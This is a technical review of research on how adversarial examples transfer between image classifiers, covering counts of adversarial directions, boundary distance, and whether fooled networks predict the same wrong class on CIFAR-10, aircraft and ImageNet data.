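Adversarial training appeared to work even though it moved the boundary so little. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that such defences mainly make the gradient a poor guide to where the boundary is. A follow-up paper, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), supports this for training on single-step attacks. It tested an adversarially trained ImageNet network, Inception v3, with an L-infinity budget of 16/256, and found that single-step attacks worked better with another network's gradient than with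 the defended network's own. Examples made on the defended network raised its error rate only from 22.0% to 26.6%, while examples made on the undefended Inception v4 raised it to 36.3%.

### Counting perpendicular directions

If two boundaries are close in many directions, many different perturbations should transfer. Tramèr and colleagues estimated how many by looking for perturbations at right angles to one another that each fool the source model, then testing each on the receiving model.

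Their most successful method looks for directions that are only partly aligned with the loss gradient $g$. Suppose $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and each has a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with $g$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of those cosines add up to at most 1, so $k\alpha^2 \le 1$. In a space of $d$ dimensions there are also at most $d$ perpendicular directions. The largest possible number is therefore

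$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,\; d\right).$$

This maximum is achievable. Rotating a set of perpendicular axes until the gradient makes the same angle with $k$ of them gives each of those $k$ a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$. With two directions, each is 45 degrees from the gradient, on opposite sides. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the maximum is 25 directions, each about 78 degrees from the gradient.

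The value of $\alpha$ depends on how much the loss has to rise. If the loss is roughly linear, a step of length $\epsilon$ along $r_i$ raises it by $\epsilon\, g^\top r_i$, which is $\epsilon\|g\|$ times the cosine. For this to be at least the required rise $\gamma$, the cosine must be at least

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon\,\|g\|}.$$

With $\gamma = 2$, $\epsilon = 5$ and $\|g\| = 2$, $\alpha$ is 0.2. Doubling the budget $\epsilon$ halves $\alpha$ and raises the count from 25 to 100. Tramèr and colleagues use the same formula but informally describe the count as proportional to $\gamma$ and inversely proportional to $\epsilon$, which is backwards. Because they did not know the required $\gamma$, they tried several values and kept the one that produced the most misclassified perturbations.

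They compared this method with two others on MNIST, giving all three an L2 budget of 5. One was a second-order method, which accounts for the curvature of the loss. The other was a convex method, which searches only the region around an image where the network is exactly linear. They filtered the images as Waseda and colleagues did.

| Networks | Method | Transfer rate for a single direction | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the receiver |
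|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Second-order | 95% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Fully connected | Convex | 17% | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| Fully connected | Gradient-aligned | 94% | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | Gradient-aligned | 69% | 15.18 | 2.24 |

On average, 56% of the directions transferred between the fully connected networks, but only 15% between the convolutional ones. The well-known figure of about 25 dimensions comes from one pair of simple networks on handwritten digits. On DREBIN, where a perturbation could flip up to 10 features, an average of 42 independent perturbations were found per input, of which 22 transferred.

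Mixtures of the directions transferred better than the separate directions. Random perturbations of length 5 within the space that the directions span fooled the receiving model 89% of the time for the fully connected pair and 63% for the convolutional pair. If the mixtures used only positive weights, they probably transferred better because they were more closely aligned with the gradient. Fifteen equally aligned directions each have a cosine of only 0.26 with the gradient, but their sum points exactly along it.

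A single flat boundary can produce a count of 25, so the count does not necessarily mean that a model has 25 separate weaknesses. If the boundary lies at distance $m$ along the gradient, a direction with cosine $\alpha$ to the gradient reaches it after a distance of $m/\alpha$, so $\lfloor(\epsilon/m)^2\rfloor$ perpendicular directions can reach it within a budget of $\epsilon$. With $m = 1$, the same boundary gives a count of 25 for a budget of 5 and four for a budget of 2.

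Liu and Wei's *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives evidence for this simpler picture. In their model, a perturbation works if it moves the image far enough along one adversarial direction, regardless of any movement at right angles to that direction. They show that this model reproduces Tramèr and colleagues' count. To test it, they took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and gradually turned random perturbations towards the direction PGD had found, keeping their length fixed. For most images, accuracy stayed high and then dropped abruptly, typically falling from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the interpolation between the two directions. The model can include several separate adversarial directions around one image, so it does not rule out distinct weaknesses, but a large count is not evidence of them.

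*Ensemble Adversarial Training* also corrects the geometry, noting that adversarial perturbations form a cone rather than a subspace, because a subspace would include the zero perturbation, which is not adversarial. Tramèr and colleagues extended the count of adversarial directions to the L-infinity bound, using perturbations that change every pixel value by the full budget. For certain values of $k$, including 4, 16 and 100, they construct $k$ perpendicular perturbations that each match the sign of the gradient on a fraction $(1 + 1/\sqrt{k})/2$ of the pixel values, which is 75% for $k = 4$ and 55% for $k = 100$. On the standard Inception v3 network, they found more than 50 adversarial directions for 30% of the 500 ImageNet pictures tested.

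Researchers still use the idea. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) describes a defence that trains the models in an ensemble to have misaligned gradients, so that fewer directions fool all of them. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites the 25-dimension figure when discussing how many transferred attacks a risk assessment must cover.

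### When accurate models must share adversarial examples, and when they need not

These results suggest the pessimistic hypothesis that if two models are accurate and easy to fool, the same adversarial examples will fool both. Tramèr and colleagues proved a version of this for some models, then built a dataset on which the hypothesis fails.

The proof concerns tasks with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a perturbation that needs no model. Let $\delta$ be half the difference between the average input of the positive class and that of the negative class. The attack moves each input along $\delta$ towards the other class.

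For a linear classifier with score $w^\top x + b$, the average scores of the two classes differ by $2\,w^\top\delta$. This difference is normally positive if the classifier is accurate. Subtracting $\delta$ from every positive input then lowers the average positive score to halfway between the two original class averages, and the classifier can no longer separate the classes reliably. A somewhat longer shift makes many inputs cross the boundary of any accurate linear classifier.

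A neural network first converts the input into features $\phi(x)$ and then applies a linear classifier to those. The same attack works on it under two conditions:

1. The final weights must point at least partly along the difference between the class averages in feature space. The cosine between the two has to be well above the model's error rate.
2. Shifting the input along $\delta$ must shift the features approximately along that feature-space difference.

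Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s with an L2 shift of 4, using the same shift for every model.

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Cosine in condition 1 | Condition 2 holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

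The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the convolutional network fails the second and still misclassifies 24% of the shifted digits. With only two classes, any two models that misclassify the same digit make the same mistake. The paper also extends the attack to all ten digits by shifting each picture along the difference between its class average and that of a chosen class. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, accuracy fell to between 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional one. The paper does not report how often the models predicted the chosen class.

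The counterexample uses altered versions of the same 3s and 7s. On the original pictures, a linear and a quadratic model each classify over 98% correctly, and FGM examples with a perturbation of L2 length 4 transfer between them more than 60% of the time. The alteration changes two pixels in the centre, which may now take negative values, so that they have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7.

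The product of the two pixels now identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can compute this product, so it learns to rely on it. A linear model can only add up weighted pixel values, and neither pixel's sign is informative by itself, so it ignores the pair and uses the shape of the digit as before. Reversing the sign of either pixel reverses the sign of the product and fools the quadratic model, but has little effect on the linear one. Ordinary FGM examples made on the linear model do not fool the quadratic model either. An attacker who wants to fool both has to combine the two perturbations.

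Both models are accurate and easy to fool, but they do not share adversarial examples, so the general hypothesis is false. The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether the same happens with any natural dataset. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) suggests that transfer is a matter of degree. It studies models that represent more features than they have dimensions, so that the features overlap. When correlations in the training data led separately trained models to arrange their features in the same way, 98% of attacks transferred. The figure was 33% with weaker, pairwise correlations and 5% with uncorrelated data.

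Measuring boundary distance also requires both models to receive the same kind of input, since otherwise there is no common line to measure along. This matters for attacks on internal activations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that perturbations of the raw image transfer between image classifiers, while perturbations of internal activations mostly do not, except occasionally in the first layer.

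### What the distance leaves out

Waseda and colleagues adopted the adversarial-direction gap as their measure of model similarity. They average it over $N = 1{,}000$ pictures that all their models classify correctly:

$$\mathrm{Dist}(F_1,F_2) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\,d(F_1,x_i) - d(F_2,x_i)\,\big|, \qquad v_i = \frac{\nabla_x J_1(x_i,y_i)}{\|\nabla_x J_1(x_i,y_i)\|_2}.$$

Here $J_1$ is the source model's loss, and both distances for picture $x_i$ run along $v_i$. A smaller value means more similar models.

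An untargeted L2 FGM example is $x_i + \epsilon v_i$, so it lies on the line along which this distance is measured. If that line crosses each model's boundary only once, the example fools the source model when $d(F_1,x_i) \le \epsilon$ and the receiving model when $d(F_2,x_i) \le \epsilon$. The distance is calculated from the difference between these two values, which also determine whether the example transfers. At least for untargeted FGM, a correlation between the distance and the fooled ratio therefore comes partly from how the distance is defined. The correlation is more informative for PGD, which leaves the line after its first step, and for targeted attacks, which follow a different gradient. Similarity scores based on internal activations avoid this problem because they do not use the attack's direction.

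The correlation is not completely built in, because the gap ignores which model's boundary is closer to the input. If the source boundary is at 1.6, receiving boundaries at 0.6 and 2.6 both give a gap of 1.0, but an FGM example of length 2 fools only the first receiving model. A receiving model can therefore look dissimilar to the source simply because it is easier to fool.

Averaging also hides differences between images. An average gap of 0.3 could mean a gap of 0.3 on every image, or no gap on nine images out of ten and a gap of 3 on the tenth. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 MNIST images, all very close to the source model's boundary. They tried each example on 100 networks that differed from the source only in their random initial weights, and recorded the share of networks it fooled. This share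 had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all examples, but only 0.02 on average among examples made from the same image, so whether an example transferred depended mainly on the image it came from.

Most importantly, the distance measures only where a model stops giving the right answer, not which wrong class it predicts instead. Suppose the source model's boundary is 0.5 from a picture of a cat, with "dog" on the other side. One receiving model has its boundary in the same place but predicts "frog" beyond it. Another has its boundary at 0.9 and predicts "dog". Their gaps from the source are 0 and 0.4, so the first counts as more similar. But if none of the three models has another boundary before 1.0, an FGM perturbation of length 1.0 makes the first receiving model predict "frog", while the second predicts "dog", as the source does.

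Two models can have similar boundaries around the class "cat" and still divide the space beyond it differently. This also answers an objection that Katzir and Elovici report from earlier work. The objection is that if similar boundaries caused transfer, the receiving model should predict the same wrong class as the source, and targeted attacks should transfer as well as untargeted ones. That would follow only if all the boundaries were similar, including those between wrong classes. Waseda and colleagues find that models separated by a smaller distance make the same mistake more often on ten-class datasets, probably because models with similar boundaries around the true class also tend to have similar boundaries between the wrong ones.

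## Same and different mistakes in ten-class experiments

Boundary distance measures where a network starts to misclassify inputs, but not which wrong class it predicts. Waseda and colleagues attacked networks trained on three ten-class datasets and recorded the wrong class that each receiving network predicted. The receiving networks ranged from near-copies of the source network to networks with different designs.

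### From near-copies to different designs

The L2 budget $\epsilon$ was 1.0 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5.0 for STL-10. FGM took one step, and PGD took ten steps of $\epsilon/5$. Each attack had an untargeted version and a targeted version, which aimed each picture at a randomly chosen wrong class. For each dataset, the experiment used 2,000 pictures that every network classified correctly. As before, the ratios leave out any picture whose adversarial version did not fool the source network.

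The table lists the kinds of receiving network, using ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 as the example source. An epoch is one pass through the training images, and a checkpoint is a copy of the network saved partway through training.

| Receiving network | What it has in common with the source | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint of the source | Everything up to that epoch | The rest of the training |
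| ResNet-18, same initial weights | Design, starting point, training pictures | Chance events during training |
| ResNet-18, different initial weights | Design, training pictures | Starting point, chance events |
| ResNet-34 (same family) | Building blocks, training pictures | Depth, starting point, chance events |
| VGG-16 or DenseNet-121 (another family) | Training pictures | Design, starting point, chance events |

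Two networks with the same initial weights still end up different because each training run shuffles the pictures into a new order. Some designs also use dropout, which adds to the difference by switching off random units during training. An earlier checkpoint from the same run is closer to the finished network than a second network trained from the same initial weights. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for 100 epochs, and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, fell to a tenth of its starting value at epoch 50. A checkpoint from epoch 80 is therefore probably very similar to the finished network.

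The Fashion-MNIST networks were much smaller. Two were fully connected, with two and four layers, and two were convolutional, with two and four convolutional layers.

All the networks for a dataset were trained on the same pictures, so the experiment cannot show what happens when the attacker and the owner of the receiving model have different data. The experiment also used only pictures that every network classified correctly, which excludes many of the hardest ones. Those pictures tend to lie close to a decision boundary, so the fooled ratios would probably be somewhat higher with a looser filter.

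### Most shared errors are same mistakes

On all three datasets, when an FGM or PGD adversarial example fooled both networks, they usually predicted the same wrong class, with a smaller but substantial number of different mistakes. In their supplement, Waseda and colleagues found the same pattern for untargeted and targeted MIM.

Most of these results appear only as bars in charts. Exact counts are available only for ResNet-18 and VGG-16 under targeted PGD, from the separate run on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures described earlier. When an example fooled both networks, they chose the same wrong class 63% of the time, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, compared with 11% for random guessing.

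Random guessing is too low a baseline for untargeted attacks, because networks confuse some classes much more often than others. Ozbulak and colleagues noticed that ImageNet classifiers put many adversarial examples in a category close in meaning to the true one, such as another breed of brown dog.

Such confusions would have to be extreme to produce 63% agreement by themselves. Suppose that, for each true class, both networks have the same most common wrong class and spread their remaining errors evenly over the other eight. If their errors were independent, each network would have to predict that wrong class in about 79% of its errors to reach 63% agreement. Even that much skew would not be enough in this experiment, because the targets were random.

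Every same mistake could also have come from a picture whose random target happened to be the wrong class that VGG-16 was already most likely to predict. This would happen by chance for about one picture in nine, or roughly 510 of the 4,586 pictures that fooled ResNet-18, and there were only 426 same mistakes. In that case, the attack would still be pushing both networks towards the target, but attacks aimed at any other class would have either failed on VGG-16 or caused a different mistake. Counts for each pair of true class and target class would show how far this is true.

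### What the correlations add

Waseda and colleagues report that the fooled ratio and the same-mistake ratio have a correlation above 0.99 across receiving networks. They read this as a strong link between transfer in general and same mistakes. But the fooled ratio $F$ is the sum of the same-mistake ratio $S$ and the different-mistake ratio $D$, so some correlation is automatic. If $S$ and $D$ varied independently from one receiving network to another, with standard deviations $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_D$, the correlation would be

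$$\text{corr}(F, S) = \frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_D^2}}.$$

This is 0.71 when the two ratios vary equally. For it to reach 0.99, the different-mistake ratio would have to vary only a seventh as much as the same-mistake ratio.

If $S$ and $D$ rise together instead, the same-mistake ratio and the fooled ratio can be almost perfectly correlated without any real agreement between the networks. For example, if seven receiving networks have fooled ratios of 10%, 20% and so on up to 70%, and each picks its wrong classes at random, the same-mistake ratio is about a ninth of the fooled ratio, or about 1% to 8%. Even with the sampling noise of 2,000 pictures, the correlation would be about 0.98. A correlation above 0.99 is therefore weak evidence that adversarial examples push networks towards the same class, and the 63% share is much better evidence.

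Waseda and colleagues also report a correlation below −0.90 between boundary distance and the same-mistake ratio, so networks with closer boundaries make the same mistake more often. This too could arise without closer networks agreeing more about the wrong class. For example, if a nearby receiving network errs on 80% of the examples and a distant one on 20%, and both choose the source's wrong class in 60% of those errors, their same-mistake ratios are 48% and 12%. A better test would compare boundary distance with $S/F$, the share of fooled cases that are same mistakes.

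Each correlation is also based on few networks. Each panel of the CIFAR-10 scatter plots in the supplement covers one source network and one attack, and has seven points, one for each receiving network. With seven independent points, a correlation of −0.90 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.46 to −0.99. The relationship is very likely real, but its strength is uncertain.

The points are not independent either. The plots include five designs, so the seven receiving networks are presumably the four other designs and three versions of the source's own. If those three versions form one cluster and the four other designs form another, the gap between the clusters could produce most of the correlation. A gap six times the spread within each cluster would give a correlation of size 0.90, even if distance and same mistakes were unrelated inside both clusters. The plots cover five source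 networks and four attacks (targeted and untargeted FGM and PGD), which makes a fluke less likely, but the same few designs appear throughout.

### Different mistakes between near-identical networks

Even very similar networks sometimes choose different wrong classes. On STL-10, about 20% of targeted FGM examples caused a different mistake when the receiving network had the same design and initial weights as the source. Sampling error is too small to explain this, at about 2 percentage points either way with up to 2,000 pictures. The 20% is a share of all the examples, including any that did not fool both networks, so the networks disagreed on at least a fifth of the examples that fooled both.

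The different-mistake ratio was only 5.5% for the ResNet-18 and VGG-16 pair above, partly because VGG-16 classified 85% of the examples correctly. Among the examples that fooled it, 37% caused a different mistake. The dataset, attack and budget also differed between the two results, so the lower ratio doesn't mean that these two networks agree more closely.

Several features of the STL-10 experiment probably make different mistakes more likely. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training pictures, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so chance may have more influence on where a network's class boundaries end up after training. The budget also allowed a larger average change per pixel value than on CIFAR-10. Targeted FGM moves a picture towards a random class in a single step, without adjusting the direction along the way, so the picture can easily end up in a third class or close to a boundary between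 two wrong classes. A small difference between the networks is then enough to change the predicted class.

Waseda and colleagues propose that such networks use non-robust features differently. These features are patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Giving a source model the same design and initial weights as the receiving model therefore does not guarantee that the two will make the same mistakes.

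### Larger budgets increase agreement without removing disagreement

Waseda and colleagues tested whether different mistakes are a side effect of weak attacks by gradually raising the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, using FGM and PGD on ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Small differences between networks matter a lot near a boundary, so a longer push towards one class might make the networks agree. Same mistakes became more common as the budget grew, but different mistakes stayed level or also increased.

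The different-mistake ratio could stay level as the budget grows for two reasons. Pictures that cause different mistakes at a small budget might still cause them at a large one, while pictures that had no effect on the receiving network begin to cause same mistakes. Or different mistakes might turn into same mistakes while new different mistakes replace them. The totals are the same in both cases, so distinguishing the two would require tracking individual pictures across budgets.

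The set of pictures also changes with the budget. A small perturbation fools the source network only on the easier pictures, while a larger one also fools it on harder ones. The receiving network is probably also harder to fool on these added pictures, which should lower the fooled ratio. The measured rise in same mistakes may therefore understate the effect of a larger budget on any given picture.

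In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) also found that the L2 length of a perturbation matters. They submitted adversarial examples to commercial image-recognition services run by Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. Transfer correlated far more strongly with the L2 length than with the largest change to any one pixel value. Adversarial examples transferred well when the L2 length was increased and that largest change was kept fixed, but those with large changes to a few pixel values and a small L2 length could transfer poorly.

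### What the decision-region plots show

To show how the three outcomes arise, Waseda and colleagues plotted networks' predictions around single CIFAR-10 pictures, one of them a bird. The unaltered picture is at the origin. The horizontal axis follows the source network's loss gradient, the same direction used to measure boundary distance, and the vertical axis follows a second direction. One unit on either axis is an L2 distance of 0.02, so an untargeted FGM example with a budget of 1.0 lies 50 units along the horizontal axis.

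The top row of plots colours each point by the class a network predicts there. The bottom row compares the source network's map with a receiving network's and colours each point as unfooled, different mistake or same mistake.

Suppose the source network classifies a picture as "bird" up to 15 units along the horizontal axis and as "deer" from there on. A receiving network classifies it as "bird" up to 20 units, "deer" from 20 to 40, and "frog" beyond 40. In this invented example, one pair of networks produces all three outcomes on one picture: only the source network is wrong between 15 and 20 units, both make the same mistake between 20 and 40, and they make different mistakes beyond 40.

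| L2 length of the FGM step | Units along the axis | Source network | Receiving network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | Bird | Bird | Not counted, since the source is right |
| 0.36 | 18 | Deer | Bird | Unfooled |
| 0.6 | 30 | Deer | Deer | Same mistake |
| 1.0 | 50 | Deer | Frog | Different mistake |

The two boundaries around "bird" are only 0.1 apart, but the outcome of a longer step depends on the boundary between "deer" and "frog", which only the receiving network has along this line. A larger budget can therefore turn a same mistake into a different one, which is one reason different mistakes may not become rarer as the budget grows. In Liu and colleagues' ImageNet plots, networks similarly agreed near the picture and diverged farther away.

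Such a plot covers two directions out of 3,072. It can show the effect of untargeted FGM exactly, but not that of PGD or a targeted attack, which usually leave the plane. The supplement has plots for several more pictures, with ResNet-18 and VGG-16 as sources. They make the geometry easier to understand, but there are too few to show how common each arrangement is.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary hardly transfer

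The supplement also reports tests of two attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the source network, rather than using a fixed perturbation size. CW, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for failing to fool the network. DeepFool treats the nearby decision boundaries as flat, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats until the prediction changes.

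On CIFAR-10, examples from both attacks hardly transferred, and failed even on the source network's own checkpoint from epoch 80. So few fooled a receiving network that Waseda and colleagues could not compare same and different mistakes. Their finding that most shared errors are same mistakes therefore applies to attacks with a fixed budget, and may not hold for minimal perturbations.

Waseda and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the perturbations, which are only just large enough to fool the source. Size is surely most of the explanation, but if it were the only cause, more examples would have transferred to the epoch-80 checkpoint. About half would transfer if the checkpoint's boundary were equally likely to lie slightly nearer to the picture than the source's or slightly farther away.

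The missing part of the explanation is probably that these attacks search for the direction in which the source network's boundary is closest. The boundary is close there partly because of a shape both networks share and partly because of chance features of the source network's final weights. The checkpoint has different chance features, so its boundary will usually be a little farther away in that direction, and the example stops short of it. Lengthening each perturbation by, say, a tenth or a half would test this explanation. If it is right, transfer to the checkpoint should rise steeply.

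Katzir and Elovici found that such details matter for examples close to the boundary. When they repeated their MNIST experiment with 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, examples made from the same picture again tended to fool a similar share of the receiving networks, but individual examples fooled different sets of networks.

CW has a setting, usually written $\kappa$, that makes the attack continue until the wrong class leads every other class by a chosen margin in score. Earlier laboratory studies found that a larger $\kappa$ improves untargeted transfer. Mao and colleagues found that in many cases it did not on the commercial services, and that the lead in probability predicted transfer better than the lead in score. When the wrong class leads the runner-up by 5 in score, it is about 150 times as probable, so a larger margin adds almost nothing to its probability.

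In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a variant of CW called CW–EOT was tested on networks that classify a picture as real or manipulated. Its examples fooled receiving detectors 19.5% of the time on average across sources. Yet for half of the detectors, more than 96% of the pictures had a successful example from at least one of the available sources. Different sources evidently produce examples that work on different pictures, so a low average transfer rate doesn't mean that a detector is robust.

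### Later studies seldom separate the two kinds of mistake

No study published from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated this experiment and counted same and different mistakes separately. Most work on transfer still treats all wrong answers alike, including Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also describes transferability across models simply as whether a perturbation made for one model can fool another.

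*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) comes closer. It filters pictures as Waseda and colleagues do and gives separate rates for untargeted and targeted transfer, but it gives no rate for different mistakes. The deepfake study could not have measured that rate, because with two classes there is only one wrong answer.

Some studies count only same mistakes as successes. *Model Mimic Attack* (Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues, 2024) counts an adversarial example as transferred only if the source and receiving models give it the same label. A receiving model that isn't fooled and one that makes a different mistake both count as failures. The attack trains a source model to imitate a receiving model whose internals are hidden, then uses PGD to make an adversarial example on the source. If the two models label the example differently, the attack adds it and the receiving model's output for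 it to the source's training data and repeats the process.

Lukyanov and colleagues prove that this eventually produces a same mistake under three conditions. The source model must closely match the receiving model on every picture collected so far, PGD must succeed on the source in every round, and the difference between the two models must change at a limited rate from one picture to another. All the adversarial examples lie within a fixed distance of the original, so if the process continued forever, some of them would be extremely close together. A new example would then be almost identical to an old one on which the two models already agree, so they would agree on the new one too. The proof does not give the number of rounds needed, but it shows that a source model can learn to make the same mistakes as a receiving model by training on the cases where they differ.

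Two older studies distinguish between same and different mistakes, but their terms can mislead. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), "targeted transferability" means both models predict the same wrong class, and "untargeted transferability" means the receiving model predicts some other wrong class. Most papers use "untargeted transferability" for any misclassification, so this study's figures are not comparable with theirs.

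Mao and colleagues counted a targeted success when the second model gave the same wrong answer as the source model, whether or not the attack had aimed at a class. Their targeted success rate is therefore a same-mistake rate in Waseda and colleagues' sense, while their untargeted rate counts any error. They compared 180 combinations of source model, training data and attack, each on 200 pictures. Untargeted attacks caused more errors than targeted ones, and also more same mistakes. But the two targeted attacks were CW and another method that keeps its perturbations as small as possible, while most of the untargeted attacks used a fixed perturbation budget. The targeted attacks may have done worse because their perturbations were smaller rather than because they aimed at a class.

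## Which wrong class is predicted: aircraft models and ImageNet categories

In CIFAR-10, only one or two classes resemble a cat, and most of the others are vehicles or quite different animals. Many datasets have much finer classes. When several classes resemble the correct one, there are more plausible wrong classes, so two fooled models can more easily predict different ones. But both models may also have scored the same similar class highly before the attack, which would make them more likely to predict the same wrong class.

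### One hundred aircraft variants

Waseda and colleagues tested fine-grained classification on FGVC-Aircraft, a set of 10,000 aircraft photographs labelled at several levels. They trained networks to recognise 100 "variants", such as the Boeing 737-700, and used the "manufacturer" labels, such as Boeing, only to analyse the errors. They attacked with FGM, PGD and MIM under an L2 budget of 5.0, as on STL-10. They do not give the image size, but at 224 × 224 pixels the budget would allow a root-mean-square change of 3.3 on the 0–255 pixel scale, less than half the STL-10 figure.

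Waseda and colleagues expected networks to make different mistakes more often here than on the ten-class datasets, unless the examples pushed them strongly towards one particular class. Untargeted attacks still caused networks to make the same mistakes at a high rate. The researchers plot this rate but don't give exact figures.

Targeted attacks produced far fewer same mistakes. In transfers from ResNet-18 to VGG-16, these made up 9.4% of fooled cases for FGM, 6.0% for PGD and 9.8% for MIM. If VGG-16 had picked a wrong variant at random, the figure would be about 1%.

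On CIFAR-10, the same two networks agreed in 63% of fooled cases under targeted PGD, against 11% for guessing. Both PGD results are about six times the guessing rate, but that makes them look more alike than they are. Suppose that an attack takes the receiving model to the source's wrong class in a fraction $a$ of fooled cases, and that in the rest the receiving model picks one of the $K-1$ wrong classes at random. The same-mistake share of fooled cases is then

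$$\frac{S}{F} = a + \frac{1-a}{K-1}.$$

Solving for $a$ gives 58% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on the aircraft images, so the attack controlled VGG-16's prediction much less often on aircraft. The number of classes may not be the only cause, because the datasets and budgets also differ.

The FGM figure is probably weaker evidence than the PGD and MIM figures that the attack pushed VGG-16 towards a particular class. A single FGM step often misses its target, so ResNet-18's wrong prediction may have been a variant similar to the true one, which VGG-16 was likely to predict anyway. PGD and MIM presumably reached their random targets more often.

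### Different mistakes and manufacturers

Waseda and colleagues also counted which pairs of wrong classes ResNet-18 and VGG-16 predicted when FGM caused them to make different mistakes. After untargeted FGM, the two classes tended to come from the same manufacturer, so when ResNet-18 predicted one Boeing, VGG-16 often predicted another. The classes came from different manufacturers more often when the attack was targeted.

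They suggest that an untargeted perturbation contains non-robust features of one variant, which the receiving network mistakes for those of a similar variant. A targeted attack is harder because it must reach one particular class, so its perturbation may depend on non-robust features that only the source network uses. They admit that the differences between targeted and untargeted attacks are "still not fully understood".

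Random targets could produce the same pattern without any features specific to the source network. Suppose the picture shows a Boeing 737-700 and the target is a Cessna. If the attack makes ResNet-18 predict the Cessna but has a weaker effect on VGG-16, then VGG-16's most likely wrong answer is another 737. The two wrong classes would then belong to different manufacturers only because the attack worked less well on VGG-16. The published counts compare the two wrong classes with each other but not with the true class. Comparing them with the true class as well would show how often VGG-16's wrong answer was close to it.

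Untargeted different mistakes may stay within one manufacturer because similar classes gain score together. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a revised version of the superposition study described earlier, analyse how this happens in a network's last layer. That layer assigns each class $c$ a direction $w_c$ and computes the class's score as $w_c \cdot h$, where $h$ is the network's internal representation of the picture. To move a picture from class $j$ to class $k$, an attack has to push $h$ across the boundary between them, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary is $w_k - w_j$. If $h$ moves straight along that direction, the score of any third class $i$ changes in proportion to

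$$w_i \cdot (w_k - w_j).$$

In a simple example, $w_i$, $w_j$ and $w_k$ are directions of length 1, where $j$ is the true class and $i$ and $k$ are two similar variants. The dot product $w_k \cdot w_i$ is 0.9, and $w_i$ and $w_k$ each have a dot product of 0.5 with $w_j$. Moving $h$ by $w_k - w_j$ raises the score of $k$ by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and the score of $i$ by $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, which is 80% as much. If $i$ scored slightly higher than $k$ in the receiving network on the clean picture, that network may well predict $i$ while the source predicts $k$. Stevinson and colleagues did not study aircraft, but this mechanism would produce the pattern that Waseda and colleagues found.

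The count of different mistakes also depends on how specific the labels are. If Waseda and colleagues had scored the same predictions by manufacturer, many of the untargeted different mistakes would have become same mistakes. Others would have disappeared, because a model that mistakes one Boeing for another still gets the manufacturer right.

### Where transferred ImageNet examples end up

ImageNet has the same difficulty on a larger scale, since 130 of its 1,000 classes are dogs or their wild relatives. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* examined which classes receiving networks predict. It reused adversarial examples that Ozbulak and colleagues had made from 19,025 correctly classified pictures for their study of source images. The seven networks were AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformers ViT-Base and ViT-Large.

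Ozbulak and colleagues ran PGD for up to 50 iterations with an L-infinity budget of 38/255, and also ran CW, which has no fixed budget. Both attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. If an attack failed, they drew a new target, up to five times. After each iteration, they tested the image on the other six networks and saved the smallest change that fooled each one.

This gave 289,244 transferred examples, 173,549 from PGD and 115,695 from CW. Across the 42 ordered pairs of the seven networks, PGD transferred in 22% of the possible cases and CW in 14%. Ozbulak and colleagues also made examples with MI-FGSM but left them out of the analysis of wrong classes, so it doesn't show which classes momentum attacks produce.

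For each transferred example, the study recorded how the receiving network had ranked the eventual wrong class on the clean picture. The true class always ranked first, so the top five contained four wrong classes. The predicted class was one of those four for 71.1% of the transferred examples, and had ranked second or third for 59.6%. Uniform guessing among the 999 wrong classes would give 0.4% and 0.2%. The paper's text also reports 215,717 top-five cases, which would be 74.6%. This is probably a misprint for 205,717, which matches the 71.1% in its tables.

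The top-five share was nearly the same for PGD (71.5%) and CW (70.5%) but varied a lot between receiving networks. On pictures of living things, it ranged from 87% for AlexNet, the oldest of the seven, to 56% for ViT-Base.

Saving the smallest successful change probably raised these figures, because it stops the attack just after the picture crosses the receiving network's decision boundary. At that point, the network is most likely to predict a class it already ranked highly. With a few more iterations, it might have predicted the target class for some of the same pictures.

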